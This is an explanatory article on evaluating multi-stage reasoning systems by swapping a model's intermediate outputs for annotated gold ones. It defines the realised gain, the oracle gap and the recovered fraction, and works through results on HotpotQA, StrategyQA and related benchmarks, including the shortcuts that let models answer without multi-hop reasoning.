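# Replacing a model's intermediate outputs with gold ones in multi-stage reasoning benchmarks

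## What the substitution measures

Many tests of machine reasoning require a system to produce an intermediate output before it answers. A system that answers questions from Wikipedia must first find the right passages. A system that answers questions about a picture may first list the objects in it, or write a short program such as "filter the red things, then count them". The answering stage then turns the question and the intermediate output into an answer. A wrong answer alone does not show which stage failed.

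The builders of a benchmark often record the correct intermediate output for each question, called the gold intermediate, as well as the correct answer. Researchers commonly give the answering stage this gold intermediate in place of the system's own and measure how much the score changes. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026), for instance, uses this method on chatbots that store notes about past conversations. It distinguishes cases where the system left needed information out of its notes from cases where the retriever failed to return information the notes contained.

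The change in score is simple to compute, but readers can overinterpret it because some of the change may come from the gold labels rather than the model's own ability.

### One question, three test runs

*HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions, most of which need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. To answer one of them, a reader must name the earlier band of a Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the group's album "Apple" came out. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as the singer Andrew Wood. The paragraph on the album "Return to Olympus" connects Wood to the band Malfunkshun, which is the answer. The crowd workers who wrote the questions also marked the sentences needed to answer them, called supporting facts. For this question, they marked five of the eight sentences in the two paragraphs.

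A two-stage system for this question would first pick sentences out of ten paragraphs, two relevant and eight not, and pass them to an answering stage. If it picks three sentences about Mother Love Bone and none about the other album, the word "Malfunkshun" never reaches the answering stage, which will probably name the wrong band unless it learned the right one in training. Given the five marked sentences instead, the answering stage has all the information it needs, though it can still get the answer wrong.

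The comparison uses three test runs. In the empty condition, the answering stage receives the question without an intermediate output, and its score is S_none. In the predicted condition, it receives the question and the output of the system's own first stage, and its score is S_pred. In the gold condition, it receives the question and the gold intermediate output, and its score is S_gold. The questions, answering stage, instructions and scoring rule must stay the same across all three runs, or differences between the scores will be hard to attribute to the intermediate output.

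Researchers should run the empty condition, which they often skip. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, removed parts of the input from several popular reading tests and found that models often did surprisingly well on what remained. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, one of those tests, models that saw the passage but not the question got more than half the answers right. A decent score in the predicted condition is therefore weak evidence that the intermediate output contributed anything.

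Three scores yield three differences:

- The realised gain, S_pred minus S_none, is what the system gets from the intermediate output it produced itself.
- The oracle gap, S_gold minus S_pred, is what it gains when somebody swaps in the gold one.
- The available advantage, S_gold minus S_none, is the whole distance from nothing to gold. It equals the realised gain plus the oracle gap.

Dividing the realised gain by the available advantage gives the recovered fraction:

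recovered fraction = (S_pred − S_none) / (S_gold − S_none)

Many studies report only one of these differences. The chatbot study above compares gold retrieval with each system's best real retrieval, which is an oracle gap. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, compares models given no supporting text with models given the Wikipedia page that the annotators used, which is an available advantage. This comparison can distinguish not knowing the facts from failing to assemble them into a list, but it doesn't measure how well any system would find the page.

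### Exact match and F1

For text answers the score is usually exact match or F1. Both go back to *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading comprehension dataset. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer once the scorer has stripped out punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit. It treats the system's answer and the reference answer as unordered bags of words and measures their overlap, for which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a compact formula:

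F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If a question has several reference answers, the scorer keeps the best match, and then averages over questions.

One near miss in *SQuAD* was "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Without the article, the phrases have two and four words and share two, so F1 is 4/6, or 0.67, while exact match is zero. Such cases are why people taking the *SQuAD* test scored 86.8% on F1 but only 77.0% on exact match. They matter for substitution experiments because a gold intermediate may change an answer's wording as well as its correctness. If the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the gold intermediate only leads the answering stage to drop "movement of the", exact match rises from 0 to 1, while F1 rises from 0.67 to 1.

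### Why no single number gives the recovered fraction

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, sets out a protocol of four runs on the same questions. The model answers with no evidence, with the full context (a long input that contains the evidence and a lot of other text), with the short selection that a retriever made, and with the annotated evidence alone. The first and last of these are the empty and gold conditions. Writing S_c for the score in either of the other two, Xia defines

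ONCU(c) = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

where the name stands for oracle-reference normalized context utilization. With retrieved evidence as c, this is the recovered fraction. With full context as c there is no separate first stage, and the ratio measures how well the model finds and uses evidence buried in a long input.

Xia's main theoretical point, argued by counterexample, is that no single score or difference is enough to determine this ratio. Two systems might both score 0.60 with their own evidence, while one scores 0.10 in the empty condition and the other 0.50. They would have the same leaderboard score, but the first gained 0.50 from its evidence and the second gained 0.10.

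Xia's example doesn't include a gold score. If that score were 0.80 for both systems, the first would have recovered 0.50 of the available 0.70, or 71%, and the second 0.10 of the available 0.30, or 33%. The oracle gap would be 0.20 for both, so a researcher who ran only the predicted and gold conditions, which is the usual experiment, would conclude that the two first stages were equally good.

The realised gain fails too, for the opposite reason. In another of Xia's examples, two systems both gain 0.30 over the empty condition, but gold evidence would have raised one score by 0.40 and the other by 0.80, so the systems recovered 75% and 37.5% of the possible gain. The table compares the four systems, assuming a score of 0.10 in the empty condition for C and D.

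| System | S_none | S_pred | S_gold | Realised gain | Oracle gap | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 71% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 33% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 75% |
| D | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 37.5% |

Measuring the first stage directly doesn't avoid this problem. A retriever can return every gold passage and the answering stage can still give the wrong answer, so the retrieval score can be high even when the recovered fraction is near zero.

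Any two of the three differences determine the ratio, since the third follows by arithmetic, but different sets of differences can give the same ratio. If gold outputs would give a score of 0.80, a system that climbs from 0.10 to 0.45 has recovered half of the advantage, and so has one that climbs from 0.78 to 0.79. Only the first is a substantial improvement. The raw scores should therefore appear with the ratio, as Xia's protocol requires.

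### When the ratio is invalid

The recovered fraction makes sense only if S_gold exceeds S_none. If the two are equal, the formula divides by zero. If S_gold is lower, the denominator is negative, and a system can get a high recovered fraction even though its own evidence hurts it. Suppose a system scores 0.70 with no evidence, 0.60 with its own and 0.65 with gold. Its own evidence lowers its score by ten points, but the formula divides −0.10 by −0.05 and returns 2, a recovery of 200%.

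In real data, gold evidence sometimes fails to beat the empty condition. The model may already know the answers, the annotators may have marked too little text, or the score may be insensitive to the extra evidence. Xia groups questions by type, discards each group in which gold fails to beat the empty condition, and reports how many remain (on one HotpotQA sample, nine or ten of 38 groups dropped out, depending on the model). This rule is sensible, but the resulting average describes only the types of questions on which gold evidence helped, not the whole benchmark.

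The recovered fraction is hardly more useful when its denominator is slightly above zero than when it is negative. Cengiz (2026), in *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law*, tested a language model on 300 multiple-choice questions from Polish law entrance examinations, whose official key names the article of law behind each answer. The model answered 278 correctly with no legal text, 283 with the gold article, and 289 with the articles found by one of Cengiz's retrieval systems. The recovered fraction would be 11/5, or 220%, with a denominator of only five questions. The retrieval run's differences from the other two runs were not statistically significant. Retrieval had almost no room to improve the score because each question had only three options and the model had already learned much of the material.

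Cengiz therefore replaced answer accuracy in the ratio with the number of questions for which the model names the right article as the legal basis of its answer. That number was 141 with no text, 202 with the system's own retrieval and 211 with the gold article, which gives a ratio of 61/70, or 87%. The questions, model and retrieval system are the same as before, but this score had room to rise.

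Negative values can be informative as long as the denominator is sound. When Cengiz supplied random articles from the correct statute, the model named the right article less often than with no text at all, 37.7% against 47.0%, for a ratio of −0.40. The plausible but wrong text made the model miss articles it could name unaided. Xia clips the ratio to the range from 0 to 1 for averages but keeps the raw values, because clipping would turn a value like −0.40 into zero.

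### Gold is a reference, not a ceiling

Researchers often call the gold condition an "oracle" or an "upper bound", but both names are too strong. Gold evidence is the text that an annotator thought sufficient. As Xia points out, it may omit a neighbouring sentence, an alternative name or a second statement of the same fact, any of which could help a model and may still be present in a longer context. In *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width* (2026), a study of retrieval from long stored archives, the answering model scored 69.66% with gold evidence only and 74.16% with the entire archive of roughly 70,000 tokens. The gold score was therefore not an upper bound, although the difference was not statistically significant and so does not show that the extra text helped.

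The size of the oracle gap also depends on which text the researcher treats as gold. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) tested two choices with the same system on questions from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Ordinary retrieval scored 58.57. Replacing the retrieved text with the document that TriviaQA supplies raised the score to 60.61, a gap of about 2 points. Replacing it with a relevant document from the pretraining data of the language model, Pythia, raised the score to 68.28, a gap of nearly 10 points.

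The effect of the substitution also depends on what the answering stage was trained on. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built two-stage models that grade arthritis from knee X-rays. The first stage, g, turns an image x into ten clinical features such as bone spurs, and the answering stage, f, computes the grade from those features alone. The normal output is f(g(x)), and the substitution replaces g(x) with the features c that radiologists recorded, giving f(c). Koh and colleagues trained some answering stages on the radiologists' features and others on the first stage's predictions. Those trained on the radiologists' features did slightly worse than the others in normal use, but better when all ten features were gold.

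In one version of Koh and colleagues' model, gold features slightly increased the error. They had trained both stages together, with little weight on getting the features right, and the values passed between the stages no longer matched their labels well. A correct value for "bone spur" therefore differed from what the answering stage had learned to use. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) similarly finds that when the answering stage learns from predicted features, those features can carry extra information about the answer that the gold values lack. An oracle gap measured on such a model partly reflects this mismatch and can understate how good the gold information is.

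### Labels in training and labels at test

All of the X-ray models learned from gold features, but none needed them to grade a new X-ray. This is intermediate supervision, which uses gold intermediates only as training targets, so that the system learns to produce its own. Substitution supplies them at test time. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) makes this distinction for explanations written by people, and warns that if a model receives such explanations at test time, the contribution of human labelling can be mistaken for an improvement in the model. The risk is greatest where the explanation reveals the answer, as free-form explanations tend to do.

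Crossing the two uses gives four combinations.

| | No gold at test | Gold at test |
|---|---|---|
| **No gold in training** | The model learned from questions and answers only and works alone | The same model receives the correct intermediate |
| **Gold in training** | The model learned from correct intermediates but now works alone | The same model receives the correct intermediate |

Comparing the two cells on the left shows how training affected what the models learned to compute, since neither model gets gold intermediate outputs at test time. Comparing cells within a row shows how much a model's score depends on its input, since the model stays the same and only the input changes. The oracle gap is a comparison within a row. Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right changes both the training and the input, so the difference can't be attributed to either one alone.

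*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann et al., 2019) reports figures for three of the four cells. Rajani and colleagues asked people to explain the correct answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. A classifier built on the language model BERT scored 63.8% without explanations, 65.5% with human explanations in training but none at test, and 89.8% with human explanations in both. They also trained a second language model, GPT, to write explanations from the question and the options. With GPT's explanations in both training and test, the classifier scored 72.6% without human input at test.

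The full 26-point gain, from 63.8% to 89.8%, should not be credited to explanations alone. A system that had to write its own explanations gained 8.8 points. The other 17.2 depended on explanations written by people who had already seen the right answer, and 58% of those explanations contain it. Rajani and colleagues call the setting with human explanations unfair and present it only as an oracle. The human labels don't account for all of the 8.8 points either, since GPT's own knowledge also contributed. And because the classifier was trained on different inputs for each run, these comparisons are less controlled than a substitution into one fixed model.

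Rajani and colleagues leave out the condition in which a model receives gold intermediate outputs at test time but not in training. That condition has become common. In Xia's experiments, for example, off-the-shelf language models receive annotated evidence in the prompt, with no further training on the benchmark.

Intermediate supervision doesn't always help. Hase and Bansal reviewed several earlier attempts to use written explanations as training targets and found no gain in task accuracy in any of them. Supplying gold explanations as inputs can also make the supervision less effective. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), agents learned better when they had to predict explanations during training, but learning suffered when they also received the same explanations as inputs, presumably because they could copy the explanations without working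 out the task.

A model can score well in the lower left cell whether it computes its answer from the intermediate output or merely writes that output along the way, and Xia is explicit that scores under different evidence conditions cannot distinguish the two. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) examined the model's internal computation in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one, then altered the model's internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. If the model computes from that state, its next state should follow from the altered value. It did on 80% of items in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

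In those trials, Shih and colleagues supplied the correct earlier states, which is itself a gold condition. When the model wrote its own states, the effect remained strong in the second version, at about 86% for each of the next three states, but was weaker in the first.

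## HotpotQA: gold paragraphs and gold supporting facts

When Yang and colleagues released HotpotQA, they used the sentences marked as supporting facts in both training and testing. Training a model to predict these sentences raised its answer score by about 2 points. Giving a model only these sentences to read raised the score by about 11. The larger gain doesn't show that the model connected information across paragraphs, because a model can benefit from gold sentences without doing so.

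### How crowd workers wrote the questions

Yang and colleagues started from the links between Wikipedia articles. If the first paragraph of one article links to another article, the subject of the second can often serve as a bridge between the two. To answer their example question, "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", a reader must work out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then find his birthday. Some links make poor bridges. For example, many articles link to a country but have little in common with it. The team therefore kept only linked articles from 591 categories they had checked by hand.

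Crowd workers saw both paragraphs and wrote a question that required both to answer. About a quarter of the questions compare two similar things, such as two basketball players, drawn from 42 lists. Some comparisons have yes or no answers. Answering "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both articles, but the Iron Maiden article is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?"

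The team then sorted the questions by difficulty. They set aside 18,089 questions by workers who had mostly written questions answerable from one paragraph, and ran an early version of their model on the rest. The 60% that this model answered correctly and with high confidence went into the training set. The 7,405 development questions come from the remainder, so the scores below are for questions that a very similar model had answered incorrectly or with low confidence.

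HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, the system receives the two gold paragraphs shuffled together with eight others that a word-matching search returned for the question. In the full-Wikipedia setting, the system must search the opening paragraphs of more than five million articles. The baseline's search kept ten paragraphs per question, and only 56% of the gold paragraphs were among them.

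### From 34 points to 67

The baseline is a neural reading model that answers with a span of text or with yes or no. For intermediate supervision, Yang and colleagues added a classifier that predicts whether each sentence is a supporting fact, and trained it jointly with the answering part. The classifier doesn't filter the text, so no separate first stage passes selected text to the answering part. In the distractor setting, the counterpart of the predicted condition is the model reading all ten paragraphs.

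| Text the model reads | Trained to predict supporting facts | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten paragraphs retrieved from all of Wikipedia | Yes | 34.36 | 24.68 |
| Two gold paragraphs and eight distractors | No | 56.19 | 42.79 |
| Two gold paragraphs and eight distractors | Yes | 58.28 | 44.44 |
| Two gold paragraphs only | Not stated | 63.58 | 48.38 |
| Supporting facts only | Not stated | 66.98 | 51.95 |

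The full-Wikipedia model had intermediate supervision, so its score should be compared with 58.28, not 56.19. On that comparison, guaranteeing that both gold paragraphs are among the ten adds 23.92 points, by far the largest gain from any step. Nearly all of it comes from bridge questions, where F1 rises from 30.42 to 59.09. F1 on comparison questions rises only from 50.70 to 55.05, because these questions usually name both articles the search has to find.

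Intermediate supervision adds 2.09 points. Removing the eight distractor paragraphs adds another 5.30, and cutting the two gold paragraphs down to the sentences marked as supporting facts adds 3.40, for a total gain of 10.79 over the model without intermediate supervision.

Yang and colleagues treated the 11 points as an estimate of the most that supervision could achieve, and concluded that their own use of the labels was "most likely suboptimal". A model trained on the labels still has to find the sentences itself, and theirs picked exactly the marked set for only 22% of the questions. To gain all 11 points, it would have had to choose the same sentences as the annotators.

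The later *Bactrainus* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) trained separate language models to select paragraphs, select sentences and answer. With an answering model built on Llama 3.1 8B, F1 was 85.56 on the system's own selected sentences and 86.46 on the gold ones. With the 70B model, the scores were 89.01 and 90.01. The oracle gap had shrunk to about one point, so the system nearly matched its gold-sentence score without labels at test time, even though its selector matched the annotators' exact set for only 66% of the questions. Much of the rise in absolute scores came from training the answering model, which added about 12 points for the 8B version on gold sentences alone.

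### Were the gold-only models retrained?

Yang and colleagues say that the gold text was the model's only context in the last two rows of the table. They don't say whether they trained new models for those rows or gave shorter inputs to an existing one.

If the model stayed fixed, the experiment is a true substitution, but a model trained on ten paragraphs received only two paragraphs or a handful of sentences, and the unfamiliar format may have lowered its score. If the model was retrained, it never had to learn to ignore distractors, so the 11 points would reflect both the better input and the different training.

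The HotpotQA paper also doesn't specify whether the sentence classifier was active in the gold runs. If it was, those runs should be compared with 58.28, and the gain from supplying supporting facts is 8.70 points instead of 10.79. Either way, supplying the labels raised the score by at least four times as much as training on them did.

Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019), in *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, retrained the answering model for each kind of input. Their first stage extracts a chain of sentences that leads from the question towards an answer. They trained it without human supporting facts, using chains that a program had built by linking sentences with shared names. The BERT-based answering model scored 75.4 F1 on gold supporting facts, 66.0 on the single best chain and 70.3 on the best five chains merged. The oracle gap is therefore 9.4 points for the single chain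 and 5.1 for the merged chains.

The score rose with the share of inputs that contained the answer. The single chain contained it for 76.3% of questions, the merged chains for 88.1%, and the gold supporting facts for every question. Some of the gap in scores may therefore come from whether the input contained the answer.

### What the choice of sentences gives away

Choosing the supporting sentences is part of the multi-hop task. Anyone who picks out the five supporting facts for the Mother Love Bone question has already worked out that the member who died was Andrew Wood and that the article on "Return to Olympus" is about his earlier band. The workers who chose them also knew the answer. A model given these five sentences therefore only has to do the last step.

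The annotators left out the sentence about "Return to Olympus" that mentions Pearl Jam, so moving from gold paragraphs to gold sentences removes a possible wrong answer as well as some irrelevant text. The remaining text names only two bands, Mother Love Bone and Malfunkshun, and the question rules out Mother Love Bone. A model that just looks for another band will answer correctly without knowing who Andrew Wood was.

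*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) reports that a sentence picked at random from the text supplied with a HotpotQA question contains the answer 5.4% of the time. The supporting facts average 2.4 sentences per question, and at least one of them contains the answer. A random pick from the gold sentences should therefore contain the answer about 40% of the time, more than seven times as often.

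A model can often pick the right answer from a short list of candidates without reading the text. Chen and Durrett turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random names from the paragraphs to each correct answer. A model that saw only the question and the ten options chose correctly 68.01% of the time. Guessing would score 10%, and a stronger model that also read the paragraphs scored 70.01%. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that random names are easy to rule out, since many are of the wrong type, such as a person when the question asks for a city. Gold sentences can make the answer similarly easy to find when they mention only one thing of the right type.

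### Questions that one paragraph can answer

Many HotpotQA questions have this weakness even with all the distractors in place. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min, Wallace and colleagues built a model that cannot combine paragraphs. It uses BERT to read each of the ten paragraphs separately, proposes an answer from each and estimates how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate.

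This model scored 67.08 F1 in the distractor setting, where the best system on the leaderboard at the time scored 69.76. Its score is also close to the 66.98 that the original baseline reached with gold supporting facts. BERT is a much stronger reader than the 2018 baseline, so the two models may have reached similar scores in different ways, but a score of 67 on HotpotQA doesn't require multi-hop reasoning.

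One of Min and colleagues' questions asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo was established to protect. The reader is meant to learn first that the reserve protects the bonobo, and then that the bonobo used to be called the "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer without reading about the reserve.

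People can take the same shortcut. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.37 F1 with all ten paragraphs. Another group, who did not see one of the two gold paragraphs (the one without the answer), scored 82.06, about 5 points lower.

Min and colleagues then examined 100 bridge questions by hand:

| What the question required | Share |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% |
| One paragraph, because the distractors contained no plausible rival answer | 35% |
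| One paragraph, because part of the question was redundant | 26% |
| One paragraph, because the question had only one step | 8% |
| Wrong or ambiguous annotation | 4% |

Yang and colleagues had judged that only about 6% of the questions in their own sample could be answered from one paragraph. They classified the reasoning each question called for, whereas Min and colleagues looked for any way to reach the answer given the ten paragraphs supplied.

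Giving a model only the gold paragraphs probably increases the share of questions it can answer by a shortcut. One question in the 27% group asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology. It needs two steps because the distractors describe several other universities. A gold-only run removes those distractors, so the model no longer needs to identify Hefferline's university.

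Better distractors only partly solved the problem. When Min and colleagues chose distractors to fool their one-paragraph model, its score fell from 67.08 to 46.84, but retraining on similar distractors raised it to 60.10. The model had found other cues and still did not combine paragraphs. Because retraining can shift a score on altered input by this much, it matters that Yang and colleagues left open whether they retrained their model.

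Min and colleagues' most direct evidence on gold substitution comes from a search over Wikipedia. Their one-paragraph model scored 39.12 with 500 retrieved paragraphs and 53.12 when they added the two gold paragraphs. This 14-point gain is larger than the 11-point gain in the original HotpotQA table, and it came from a model that cannot relate one paragraph to another.

Chen and Durrett found much the same with single sentences. Their model scores each sentence separately and picks the one most likely to contain the answer, and its choice was right for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions. One question asks in what city the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. A model is meant to use a sentence connecting the family to the Oberoi Group, but it can go directly to the sentence that places the group's head office in Delhi because that sentence shares so many words with the question.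 The figure probably overstates how many questions such a model could answer in full, since a sentence may contain several plausible answers.

### A test for disconnected reasoning

These studies had to build deliberately limited models. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) introduced a test that works on any model. The paper defines disconnected reasoning as reasoning that uses neither part of the evidence to select and interpret the other.

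The test splits a question's supporting facts into two groups and runs the model twice, each time with one group deleted from the text. Each run returns an answer and a confidence score, and the test keeps the answer with the higher score. If that answer is correct, the model could have reached it without having both groups in the same input.

In the Oberoi question, one run would lack the sentence that connects the family to the Oberoi Group. The model could still match words to find "Delhi" and answer with high confidence. The other run would lack the Delhi sentence and probably produce a low-confidence guess. The rule would keep "Delhi", and the question would count as answerable by disconnected reasoning.

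The same procedure applies to choosing supporting facts. If the sentences selected in the two runs together cover the full gold set, the model has identified all the evidence without relating its parts. HotpotQA's supporting-fact score therefore may not show that a model followed the intended reasoning steps, although people sometimes read it that way.

A researcher could apply the test to a gold condition by supplying half of the gold sentences at a time. Any part of the oracle gap that remains doesn't depend on combining the two halves. The part that disappears is harder to interpret, because the test detects only shortcuts that avoid combining the halves, and a model that needs both may still be combining them in a shallow way.

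### Current language models with gold evidence

The models in these early experiments had learned little beyond their training questions. Current language models may have already learned many of the answers, so the empty condition matters more. HotpotQA's original table doesn't include one, but Barati and colleagues report it for Llama 3.1 models not trained on the benchmark.

| Text supplied | Llama 3.1 8B, F1 | Llama 3.1 70B, F1 |
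|---|---|---|
| Question only | 29.76 | 41.85 |
| All candidate paragraphs | 57.20 | 58.61 |
| Gold paragraphs and two hard distractors | 65.53 | 70.96 |
| Gold paragraphs | 72.44 | 79.23 |
| Gold supporting facts | 74.52 | 80.04 |

The 70B Llama model has a larger oracle gap than the 8B model, 21.43 points against 17.32, though it scores higher in every row. It also gains less from the full set of paragraphs, because it already scores higher without them. With the full set as the predicted condition, the recovered fraction is 61% for the 8B model and 44% for the 70B model. Cutting gold paragraphs down to gold sentences added 3.40 points for the 2018 baseline, but it adds only about 2 points for the 8B model and less than 1 for the 70B model.

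Distractors can make a model miss the relevant documents, or notice them but fail to combine them. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, tried to separate these two failures on two newer benchmarks. MuSiQue contains questions built from chains of Wikipedia facts and designed to block common shortcuts. NeoQA contains multiple-choice questions about invented news events, which no model can have memorised. Zhang and colleagues supplied 18 documents with each question, two of them gold, and varied the gold documents' positions in the list.

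On MuSiQue, the position of the gold documents made a large difference. Ministral 8B exactly matched the reference answer on 29.71% of questions when both gold documents were in the first third of the list, and on 18.67% when both were in the middle third. With one document in each of these thirds, it matched on 21.54%, closer to the worse figure. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect, where the document the model is most likely to overlook largely determines whether it answers correctly.

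With the 16 distractors removed, Ministral reached 37.40%. Llama 3.1 8B rose from an average of 23.28% with all 18 documents to 40.45% with only the gold ones, an oracle gap of 17 points. Zhang and colleagues also tested a partial form of gold, in which they kept all 18 documents but added a sentence identifying the two that held the answer. This raised Llama's accuracy by 7 to 12 points, depending on position. Much of its oracle gap therefore came from failing to pick out the right documents, though the gain is an upper estimate of that failure because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the hint may also make the documents easier to combine.

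Even with only the gold documents, none of the six model configurations answered more than 45% of the two-step MuSiQue questions correctly. Exact-match scoring explains some of the shortfall, because it rejects a correct answer given as a full sentence. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a softer rule would add 8 to 15 points. Qwen2.5-7B scored higher in one run with all 18 documents and an instruction naming two of them (23.52%) than with the gold documents alone (19.58%).

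Models can also still take the old shortcuts in the gold-only runs. One MuSiQue question asks which county Lloyd Dane's birthplace is in. The excerpts Zhang and colleagues print from its two gold documents mention only one county, so a model could find the answer without working out where Dane was born.

They also ran an empty condition, in which almost every model scored near zero. They take this as confirmation that the models relied on the documents and not on memory. But their instructions told the models to use only the documents and let them declare a question unanswerable, which most did almost every time. The near-zero scores therefore mainly show that the models followed instructions. On NeoQA, which asks about events that never happened, Qwen2.5-7B declared only 61% of the questions unanswerable. Without any documents, it answered 15% of all the questions correctly, or almost four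 in ten of those it attempted. The answer options must have helped, and S_none might have been much higher if the test had forced every model to choose.

Xia measured all the conditions on the same questions, 200 from HotpotQA and 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA. The protocol doesn't mention an option to decline to answer. 2WikiMultiHopQA includes annotated reasoning paths and appears to have fewer shortcuts that let a model answer from one paragraph. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), which introduced the dataset, a single-hop BERT model scored 8.7 F1 points lower on it than on HotpotQA.

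The table gives Xia's average F1 scores in points. The recovered fractions are calculated from these averages, whereas Xia computes a fraction for each group of questions and averages those. The two methods agree to within 4 percentage points on HotpotQA but differ by up to 11 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where Xia's figure for Gemma3 with full context is 37% rather than the table's 48%. "Retrieved" means three short chunks of text found by word matching.

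| Benchmark and model | No evidence | Retrieved | Full context | Gold | Recovered by retrieved | Recovered by full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 24.1 | 59.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66% | 94% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 30.1 | 55.8 | 68.9 | 79.5 | 52% | 79% |
| HotpotQA, Gemma3-12B | 29.1 | 56.1 | 66.8 | 79.1 | 54% | 75% |
| HotpotQA, Llama3.1-8B | 28.2 | 55.2 | 64.9 | 76.1 | 56% | 77% |
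| HotpotQA, Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 35.2 | 59.2 | 74.4 | 83.0 | 50% | 82% |
| 2Wiki, Qwen2.5-14B | 18.6 | 37.8 | 54.9 | 77.4 | 33% | 62% |
| 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | 27.4 | 40.0 | 56.0 | 73.5 | 27% | 62% |
| 2Wiki, Gemma3-12B | 31.4 | 39.5 | 53.7 | 78.3 | 17% | 48% |
| 2Wiki, Llama3.1-8B | 28.2 | 36.1 | 47.2 | 72.5 | 18% | 43% |
| 2Wiki, Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 27.8 | 40.9 | 62.5 | 79.9 | 25% | 67% |

On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 and Mistral score almost the same with retrieved text, 59.0 and 59.2. Yet Qwen2.5 recovers 66% of the available advantage and Mistral only 50%, because Mistral's baseline is 11 points higher and its score with gold text is 6 points higher. Xia illustrated the same ambiguity with invented systems.

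On both benchmarks, scores mostly fall between 24 and 35 without evidence and between 72 and 83 with gold evidence. The benchmarks differ in the scores between these two ranges, partly because of weak retrieval. When Xia replaced the three chunks with 16 from a retriever that matches meaning instead of words, Qwen2.5 rose from 37.8 to 46.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, still below the score with full context. Its recovered fraction rose from 33% to 48% with the same answering model.

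In HotpotQA, gold evidence failed to beat no evidence only in groups made up of comparison questions. In these groups, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma scored between 70 and 78 with the question alone, and gold evidence lowered Qwen3's score from 74 to 70. A question such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" names both possible answers, so a model can answer correctly with a little background knowledge or a lucky guess.

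Xia tested Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, as did Barati and colleagues. The model scored similarly in the two studies without evidence (28.2 and 29.8) and with gold evidence (76.1 and 74.5), but with the full set of paragraphs it scored 64.9 in Xia's study and 57.2 in the other. The oracle gap was therefore 11 points for Xia and 17 for Barati and colleagues. Xia used a smaller sample, kept only questions whose supporting facts could be matched to passages, and asked the model to cite its evidence. Any of these could explain the difference.

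## Supplied sub-questions, intermediate answers and reasoning paths

The wording of most HotpotQA questions shows the steps needed to answer them, as in the question about the Radiohead singer's birthday. For questions that don't, a benchmark can also record a plan, usually a list of sub-questions, and the answer to each sub-question. A researcher can then give the model the plan, the intermediate answers or the evidence, separately or together. The work left for the model depends on which of these it receives.

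### StrategyQA: plans for questions that hide their steps

*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes/no questions that leave the reasoning steps unstated. To answer the question in the title, a reader has to think of comparing Aristotle's lifetime with the date of the laptop's invention. "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" requires the same facts but states the comparison.

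One crowd worker wrote each question and the facts behind it, another broke the question into steps, and others matched the steps to Wikipedia paragraphs. For "Can the President of Mexico vote in New Mexico primaries?", the first two steps are questions about what citizenship each role requires, and the last is "Is #2 the same as #1?". The workers who wrote the steps could see the answer to the original question. Experts who checked 100 of these sets of steps thought that 11% might depend on knowing that answer.

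Geva and colleagues trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on different inputs. Always giving the more common answer would score 53.9%, and people scored 87%.

| What the model receives | Accuracy | Gold paragraphs found in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63.6% | – |
| Paragraphs retrieved with the question | 63.6% | 17.4% |
| Paragraphs retrieved with a model-written plan | 61.7% | 19.5% |
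| Paragraphs retrieved with the gold plan | 62.0% | 28.2% |
| Gold paragraphs | 70.7% | – |
| Gold paragraphs and the plan's last step, references unfilled | 65.2% | – |
| Gold paragraphs and the plan's last step, filled with a model's own sub-answers | 72.0% | – |

Gold evidence raises accuracy by 7.1 points, and ordinary retrieval achieves none of that gain. With the gold plan, the search is clearly better but still misses most of the gold paragraphs, and accuracy doesn't rise.

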